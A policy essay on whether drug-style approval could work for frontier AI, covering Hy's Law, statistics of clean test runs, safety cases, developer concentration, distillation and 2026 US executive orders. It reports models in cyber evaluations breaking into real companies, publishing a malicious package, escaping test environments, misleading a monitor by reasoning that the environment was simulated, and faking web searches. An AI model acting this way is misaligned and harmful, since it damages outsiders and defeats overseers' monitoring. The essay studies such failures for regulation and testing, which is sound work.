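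The agency therefore looks for a milder and more common sign. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, but raised enzymes alone are a poor warning. Tacrine, an Alzheimer's drug, raises them in up to half of patients without causing severe injury. The physician Hyman Zimmerman noticed that patients did much worse if they also had jaundice, which appears when the liver fails to clear bilirubin, a yellow waste product. A healthy liver can clear far more bilirubin than it needs to, so bilirubin builds up only when the damage is extensive.

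Under the resulting rule, Hy's Law, a patient counts as a warning case if liver enzymes exceed three times the normal upper limit, bilirubin exceeds twice its limit, and nothing else explains the injury. About one in ten such patients dies or needs a transplant. The FDA considers one case in a trial programme worrying and two highly predictive of severe injury. Trials of dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, produced two cases among about 1,000 people. The FDA did not approve it, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, found fatal liver injuries.

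### Four premises

This method works if regulators can list the harms to look for, if those harms or their early signs are common enough to count, if they fall mainly on the people taking the drug, and if they appear before the trial ends. Even drugs don't always meet these conditions. Thalidomide injured patients' unborn children, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Frontier AI fits them less well:

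| Harm | Can regulators list it? | Common enough to count? | Mainly affects users? | Appears during a trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for cyberattack | Mostly | Attacks are, disasters are not | No | Often |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | Only in outline | Minor lapses are | No | Perhaps not |
| Gradual social harm | Partly | Often | Partly | Rarely |

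Cyberattacks come closest to meeting the conditions because they are common and investigators know how to recognize them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation in which attackers used the company's model before it detected and stopped them. The victims were not the model's users, so a trial that followed only users might miss the harm and record a good outcome for the attacker.

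A biological attack is easy to identify as a harm, but no regulator can wait for enough epidemics to calculate a rate. Even suspicious uses are few. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research of concern. These were possible steps towards a weapon, and years could pass between such a conversation and an outbreak.

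Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Testers can count small acts of disobedience, but a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, and it may require abilities or opportunities that the model lacks during the test.

Gradual harms include emotional dependence on a chatbot, loss of skills and unfair treatment. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) observes that several widely reported cases of harm developed over many interactions. A test of single answers would miss them. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) concludes that only studies of people using AI in context can establish such effects. Those studies should also include people who don't use the AI themselves, because the AI Now Institute points out that employers, banks and police forces often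 use AI on other people. A control group may be impossible, because a model that changes the whole job market affects even people who have never used it.

A trial must measure benefits too. The institute wants developers to show what their systems are good for, while *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing approval, argues that any safety assessment should count the benefits lost through delay. These demands are compatible, but both are hard to meet for a general-purpose model. One number captures most of the benefit of the blood pressure pill, whereas no single endpoint covers benefits as different as better medical diagnosis, cheaper software and help with homework.

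### Measurable risk and deep uncertainty

A 1 in 10,000 chance of liver failure is a measurable risk, because researchers know what the harm is and can estimate how often it happens. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible harms or give them probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, concludes that testing before release cannot identify every way a model may fail.

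Expert judgement can sometimes supply an estimate where data are missing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future experiment found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory biology. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood. But a regulator would also need to know the starting likelihood, because doubling a 1% annual likelihood adds a hundred times as much risk as doubling a 0.01% one. The forecasters' views on biological risk converged after they saw an actual trial result and one another's answers. They may have converged because they were better informed, but there are too few outbreaks to check their estimates against.

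A regulator could therefore set a numerical limit for some dangers but not for others. For example, it could require a filter to block 99.9% of a known class of dangerous requests, but it could not put a figure on the risk of loss of control. If one certificate covered both, the public might take the precise figure as a measure of the model's overall safety. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks who would define "proven safe". No regulator could honestly say that a model is proven safe from harms that nobody has listed.

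### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees no harmful act. If the true chance of harm in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000.

The rule of thumb applied earlier to 1,000 tests comes from the same calculation. The upper limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to remember this "rule of three" whenever someone reports an operation with no complications.

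Hy's Law lets the FDA learn more from the same number of patients. If 3,000 closely watched patients include no Hy's Law case, the rate of such cases is probably no higher than 1 in 1,000. About a tenth of Hy's Law cases become severe, so the rate of severe injury is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the comparable ratio for an AI model, which is the fraction of its small lapses that would lead to a catastrophe.

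A rate of 1 in 1,000 would also be far too high for a popular AI service, because at 100 million requests a day it would mean 100,000 harmful acts a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10 million, a tester would need 30 million runs without a harmful act. That is feasible for short conversations, but an agent may work on one task for ten hours, and 30 million such runs would take about 34,000 years of running time, divided among however many copies the tester could run at once.

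All these figures assume independent trials. Runs of a model may not be as independent as patients in a drug trial, because every copy of the model has the same weights. Suppose the tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the model always reacts to a scenario in the same way, the tester has only 30 separate results, and the upper limit is about 1 in 10. If runs within each scenario have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard correction divides the 3,000 runs by 1 + 99 × 0.1, leaving the equivalent of about 275 independent runs and a limit of roughly 1 in 90. Writing more scenarios would lower the limit much more than repeating the old ones.

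Real copies of a model seem to fall between these extremes. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four runs of a test. But when Anthropic restarted a different model from points partway through its own attack, the model usually continued and occasionally stopped. Because copies share weights, they are also more likely to fail together in use. A prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably work on the rest, whereas one patient's rare reaction to a drug doesn't spread to other patients.

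### Capabilities as stand-ins for harm

Regulators cannot wait for attacks, so they would mostly measure what a model can do. Medicine similarly uses surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Surrogates can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

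A model's score on a biology exam is a less direct measure of epidemic risk than blood pressure is of stroke risk. For an epidemic to occur, the model must first help a person who wants to cause harm, that person must succeed in the laboratory, and public defences must fail. Researchers have begun to measure the first steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

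*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main endpoint was completing all three core tasks.

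Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6, which makes the result less reassuring. People with AI also got further through most of the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the range included no improvement.

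The models had looked much more dangerous in question-and-answer tests. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A regulator relying on that score would have overestimated what novices could do with the models of the time.

A regulator relying on the trial could now make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much newer models help novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the participants' transcripts that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave better advice. The study appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. A drug such as aspirin would not have changed in that time, but developers had already released newer AI models.

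Even so, this trial is the best available template for a drug-style test of AI because it had random assignment, a fixed endpoint and blinded assessors. Most other trials are smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's trial of its own model that involved no laboratory work, covered one pathogen and did not produce statistically significant results. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 included predicting the results of 21 private experiments. That may be a useful measure of scientific skill, but how it relates to an attack is unknown.

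Evidence on everyday misbehaviour is better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. For categories of misbehaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance.

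The method still made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched, in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The method is therefore most useful for common, fairly mild harms. For severe harms, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the link between test results and real-world harm as unsolved.

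### Safety cases

A dossier can also be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

The main claim in a safety case for a frontier model might be that releasing it will not significantly help anyone carry out a major cyberattack. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, that filters keep users from drawing on those skills, or that monitoring would catch an attack in time. A safety case suits harms that are too rare to count, because a developer with good evidence that a model cannot do something does not need to measure the rate of harm.

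A long argument can be weaker than it looks. If a case needs five claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each for unrelated reasons, the reviewer should be only 77% sure of the conclusion. A case with three defences, any one of which would be enough, is much stronger if they don't share a flaw.

A safety case also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and had become a paperwork exercise. A regulator would need staff who can find gaps in a developer's argument, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. The regulator could ask for trial data on harms it can count and a safety case for the rest, though neither would remove deep uncertainty.

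### When the test causes the harm

Approval would require developers to test dangerous abilities before release, and in 2026 such tests harmed outsiders. The four Anthropic incidents all began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. The models ran without the usual filters against cyber misuse because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the break-ins.

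In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking passwords and other credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. The package was there for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

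An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets, broke into a company's application, and stopped when it identified the target as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. In September, it revised that view, citing the models' recklessness and their biased reading of the evidence. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

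Developers already run such tests voluntarily, so this danger exists without approval regulation, but approval would make the tests compulsory and probably more numerous. Government testers face the danger too, as the British institute's incident with Mythos 5 showed. The problem also extends beyond one developer. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

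People who volunteer for drug trials have much better protection. An ethics board reviews the plan, participants give informed consent, and the first studies are small. The FDA advises researchers to consider stopping the drug if a patient's liver enzymes exceed eight times the normal limit, or stay above five times the limit for more than two weeks. Researchers should generally not give the drug again to a patient whose enzymes rose markedly. If they do, they should consult the ethics board, and the patient must know the risk and consent. Sponsors should report a possible Hy's Law case before they finish ruling out other causes.

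The companies that Claude attacked had not agreed to take part in a test. The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, and Anthropic notified the companies on 27 July. The two companies it could reach by the end of the month had not noticed the break-ins. Consent could not have protected them, because nobody knew in advance whom a model might attack. An AI regulator would have to rely on containment instead, which means checking every network connection before a test and watching the test closely enough to stop it.

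Monitoring has to work even when the model's own explanations are misleading. When Anthropic tested an existing monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

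Testers could also avoid live systems by simulating them. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the software and websites that an agent was trying to use. With enough records to draw on, it produced imitations that another model mistook for the real thing 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. A realistic simulation protects outsiders, though a model may still recognise it as a test.

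### Learning where to look

Supporters of approval can reply that drugs also had unknown harms and that regulators learned to look for them. After thalidomide, regulators demanded more thorough animal tests for birth defects. Hy's Law began as one doctor's observation about patients with jaundice, and the FDA turned it into a standard check on new drugs. The AI Now Institute credits the agency with building a field of expertise in this way.

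AI developers have started to do something similar. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It then built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may be too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified the exercise as simulated. Still, the test showed differences between models that the earlier audits had not shown.

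The reply is strongest when harms recur, society can survive the first cases, and the next product resembles the last. A warning sign from old drugs still works for new ones because human livers have not changed since Zimmerman studied them. A new AI model, however, may fail in ways its predecessors could not. Regulators could reasonably expect to learn from cyberattacks and some gradual harms. For an engineered epidemic or a serious loss of control, they would have to learn from smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026.

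## Concentration: how many developers a regulator would face

A regulator needs skilled people to find the gaps in a developer's dossier, and it needs more of them as more developers apply. Having few applicants also lets the regulator get to know each firm over several applications, and gives each firm more to lose if the regulator catches it cheating.

### The regulator's workload

Suppose five developers each release six models a year and the regulator spends 30 days reviewing each one. It receives 30 applications a year and has 30 × 30/365, or about 2.5, open at any one time. With fifty developers, it has about 25 applications open. If each review occupies ten specialists, the regulator needs about 25 specialists for five developers and about 250 for fifty.

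Six releases a year is a fair guess for a leading developer. In 2026 Anthropic brought out at least Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, although Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. But the number of developers is only one of the things that drive the workload:

| Developers | Applications from each per year | Length of review | Reviews open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
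| 5 | 6 | 30 days | 2.5 |
| 50 | 6 | 30 days | 25 |
| 5 | 6 | 300 days | 25 |
| 5 | 52 (one for every weekly update) | 30 days | 21 |

A regulator that gave five developers the FDA's ten-month review would be as busy as one that gave fifty developers a month each.

The regulator also needs enough teams for busy periods. If applications arrive at random, the regulator with five developers has more than five reviews open about 4% of the time. Five teams would therefore be enough about 96% of the time, but that is roughly twice the average number of open reviews. With fifty developers, the same margin requires 33 teams, about a third more than the average. Real releases may cluster more than random ones. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), they showed some of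 the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had observed.

The effect of a review backlog depends on whether developers can release a model without a decision. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory government evaluation before release, with a deadline after which the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the agency's capacity allows. Under approval regulation, a shortage of staff would instead delay releases, and developers and their customers would press the regulator to hurry. Khan also notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

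### Knowing the applicants

A reviewer who has read a developer's last five dossiers knows how the developer usually runs its tests and whether its earlier predictions came true. METR gained some of this knowledge about Anthropic by reviewing it several times in 2026. A regulator would need such a record to judge, for example, how often a developer's updates do harm, and a new developer doesn't have one.

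A regulator's familiarity with a small group of developers also carries a risk. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, and with five applicants, that party will always be one of the same five.

A developer with six releases a year would put six future applications at risk within twelve months if it cheated. In the earlier example, that is enough to make cheating unprofitable at a 10% chance of exposure.

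### Where the drug industry is concentrated

The drug industry has many inventors, with universities and small companies discovering a large share of new compounds. Far fewer firms can pay for the large final trials, so small companies often sell or license a promising compound to a bigger one. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir came from a small company called Pharmasset. Gilead bought Pharmasset for about $11 billion, completed the trials and won approval in 2013. Some small firms take a drug through the final trials themselves, usually with contractors to run them, so even this last stage has dozens of sponsors.

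A drug compound can be cheap to invent and very costly to prove, whereas a frontier AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and many of its tests are cheap. At advertised prices, one run of a demanding UK AISI cyber exercise on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The drug regulator partly controls how many firms reach the last stage, because it decides how much evidence to demand. The number of AI developers depends more on the cost of chips and know-how.

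Copies of AI models would also take more work to review than copies of drugs. Once a drug's patent expires, other firms can make it. The FDA is able to approve hundreds of these generic drugs a year because an applicant has to show only that its product delivers the same compound in the same way, and can rely on the original sponsor's trials for the rest. An imitation of an AI model would need a full review of its own, as would a distilled model.

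### Counting the frontier developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers five of the leading developers, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It estimates that at the end of 2025 each used the computing power of 0.6 million (SpaceXAI) to 1.7 million (OpenAI) Nvidia H100 chips. The estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between frontier AI and other business.

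Having the most chips does not guarantee having the best models. Three companies were at the frontier on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 169 points in October for the best models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and 166 for Google's. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so Google was about two and a half months behind.

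A regulator might prefer to include the firms just behind these five. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms, and Amazon now has a strong open-weight model. Adding these seven makes twelve developers and, on the assumptions above, about six reviews at once, which a modest agency could comfortably handle. The list may grow, since CAISI (2025) already saw an increasing number of Chinese companies at their country's frontier. The harder problem is that an American regulator has few ways to make a company in China apply for approval before it publishes a model's weights there.

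### Chips, cloud services and users

Concentration in frontier training is different from concentration elsewhere in the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but much of that served advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and instead rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a rival that is now part of SpaceX. A regulator that listed only the owners of data centres would therefore miss OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers.

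Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the chips that these developers use. Because there are few chip designers and cloud firms, a regulator could more easily notice a large training run, but it would still have just as many models to review. The users of AI are the least concentrated group. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users, and many businesses build on another company's model. If every business had to seek approval for its own use of AI, the regulator would face thousands of applicants even if three companies had trained all the models.

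Computing power may become more concentrated. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading companies start with 20% of the world's supply and expand it a third faster than everyone else each year. They double their share in about two and a half years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

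### The price of a training run

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The two figures are consistent because AI chips' performance per dollar has recently risen about 49% a year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

The cost of the most expensive known training runs has grown more slowly than 3.5-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to show that it rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, or about doubled each year. GPT-4's final run cost around $40 million in hardware and energy, so the most expensive run on record would now cost around $400 million. At 3.5-fold annual growth, it would have passed $2 billion. Leading companies have published little about their recent models, so the database may be missing the largest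 runs.

A newcomer would need much more money than a single training run costs. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. It has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, including the computing that serves its customers.

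The cost of training the best model can rise even as the cost of doing what last year's best model did falls sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $100 one year would cost about $8 the next and 59 cents the year after. This estimate covers the cost of using models at a fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI's training figure follows the best model of each year, which keeps getting larger.

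### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, and an Anthropic model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI (2026) calculated an average lag of four months for the first months of 2026.

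Other tests show a longer delay. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, while the results DeepSeek chose to publish suggested about two months. CAISI (2026) committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to how well a model can handle an unfamiliar task. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true delay longer.

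Cyber ability matters most here because it is already causing harm. UK AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), between two OpenAI models released in March and April.

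A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China nevertheless said that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Barry's index, which combines several tests, still put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. A follower can catch up in one dangerous skill before it catches up in general, so a regulator that relies on a single figure for the lag may underestimate the danger.

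A regulator can also infer little from the size of the lag about the damage a follower can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3, which was not the best model in the world, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

These delays effectively limit how long an approval review can take. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, and a rival working independently will publish an equally capable open-weight model in April. If the review takes 30 days, the developer can release its model in February. If it takes ten months, the developer must wait until November, seven months after anyone could download an equivalent model that hadn't been reviewed.

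### Copying through outputs

That example assumes that the rival works independently. If the rival instead trains its model on the first model's answers, delaying the first model's release also delays the rival's. The value of the regulator's veto therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers have relied on such copying to keep up.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to the House committees, networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts collected the American models' outputs, which then served as training material.

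Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

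In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in tests on 41 real software flaws, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If safeguards kept American models from demonstrating the most dangerous techniques, a model trained on their outputs would have learned little about those techniques. The results are only weak evidence of this, since a shortage of computing power or less interest in cyber work could also explain them. The advance of GLM-5.3 within months suggests that any protection was brief.

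If distillation is the main cause, approval could slow the followers as well as the leader, at least for models the developer keeps internal during the review. If distillation is a minor cause, a long review mostly holds back the firm that complies.

### American companies with Chinese models

Many American companies are using Chinese open-weight models instead of waiting for American developers to publish better ones. The House committees spent seven months studying documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that American businesses are adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. UK AISI reports that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents.

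The committees' Republican chairmen write as advocates, comparing Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American telephone networks. Their evidence that companies use the models is stronger than their evidence that this use causes harm. They also concede that much of the use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, change it, rename it and build it into another product. The six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but revenue is a poor measure of use because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing.

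These customers could avoid an approval regulator by using unapproved models. A hospital cannot easily replace a refused drug with an unapproved one from abroad, but a software company can switch models in days or months. An approval law could forbid American businesses to use unapproved models, but the regulator would then have to police thousands of users as well as review a few developers. As of August, the voluntary review that the White House set up in 2026 did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

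### Few leaders, many followers

People who expect the frontier to remain concentrated can point to the cost of training, the huge data centres and the rapid growth of the richest companies. They can also argue that Chinese developers may not keep releasing free models. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If those developers stopped publishing weights, much of the current spread of models would stop, though nobody could recall the models already in circulation.

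But the cost trend cannot continue for long. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from $400 million, a single training run would cost about $210 billion after five years, four times what OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026. Epoch AI expects the leading companies will have to slow their growth in computing power, absorb most of the industry's supply, or both. If they slow down first, followers may catch up more easily.

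Those who worry about diffusion expect the cost of training a dangerous model to fall quickly. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $400 million to train. If chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, as it has recently, and better methods also halve the computation needed each year, training a model with that ability would cost about $15 million after three years and less than $2 million after five. Using the ability would also become easier, since Epoch AI found that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within about a year.

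Both predictions can come true. Approval might cover the three or five companies at the frontier indefinitely, while the number of organisations that can train a model at any fixed level of danger grows from three to hundreds. Which number matters depends on whether society adapts to old abilities. UK AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. On that view, overseeing the leaders would be the most useful part of a regulator's job.

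Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls his claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Whether defences can keep up probably depends on the danger. Companies can patch software within months, but there is no comparable patch for human vulnerability to a new virus. If a model's ability to help with biological weapons was too dangerous to release one year, it would still be too dangerous when a hundred laboratories could reproduce it, so requiring approval only for the leading developers would delay the danger without removing it.

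### Whether approval should protect incumbents

Requiring approval would affect how many developers there are. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it tries to reach the frontier. If a review cost the applicant $5 million, it would add about 1% to the cost of a $400 million training run, but more than a third to the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations, which is about $14 million at the rental price used earlier. The delay would also hurt a start-up more if it had only one product and investors who wanted to see revenue. Whether approval keeps firms out therefore depends on where the law sets its threshold and, as Khan stresses, on who pays for the review.

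Keeping firms out has some benefits for safety. The regulator has fewer applications to review and a longer record for each firm, and the protected firms have more to lose from a scandal. By keeping firms out, approval may help create the concentration it needs to work well. Drug regulation has probably had a similar effect, since the cost of trials is one reason small inventors sell to large sponsors. An AI start-up with a good idea might also sell it to a leading developer.

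With fewer developers, customers would face higher prices and less choice, and the public might lose safer designs that a newcomer would have tried. The regulator's threat to refuse an application would also become less believable. A higher threshold or a publicly funded review would spare many small firms the cost of review, though a small firm with a dangerous model should still have to pass the same tests as a large one.

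The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest if everyone who can build a dangerous model has to get approval, but developers that publish weights from abroad do not. A strict regime could therefore discourage American start-ups that would have submitted to review, while their potential customers download models that no regulator has examined.

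## Government review of AI models in the United States: informal practice and proposed law

American law does not require developers to get the government's consent before releasing a model. Yet in the early summer of 2026, government action took two of Anthropic's models offline for weeks, and OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Approval exists in law when a statute forbids release until a regulator agrees, and in fact when a developer cannot release a model against the government's wishes. A country can have either without the other, since a regulator with the legal power to block releases could still approve every application.

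### An order withdrawn and an order signed

In spring 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials and Hassett had compared the plan to drug approval, the White House prepared its first order on reviewing frontier models. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke to him that morning or the evening before, according to the Washington Post, cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Trump then called off the signing ceremony and told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead in AI.

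The draft gave the government little legal power to block anything. It offered the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, if the developer agreed, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, and within weeks that worry looked more reasonable.

On 2 June Trump signed an order that Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls nearly identical to the shelved one. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted, and the maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The cut matters because waiting reduces the American leaders' lead over their followers. In early December the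 best open-weight model was 93 days behind, so a 90-day wait would have used up almost all of that lead, and a 30-day wait about a third.

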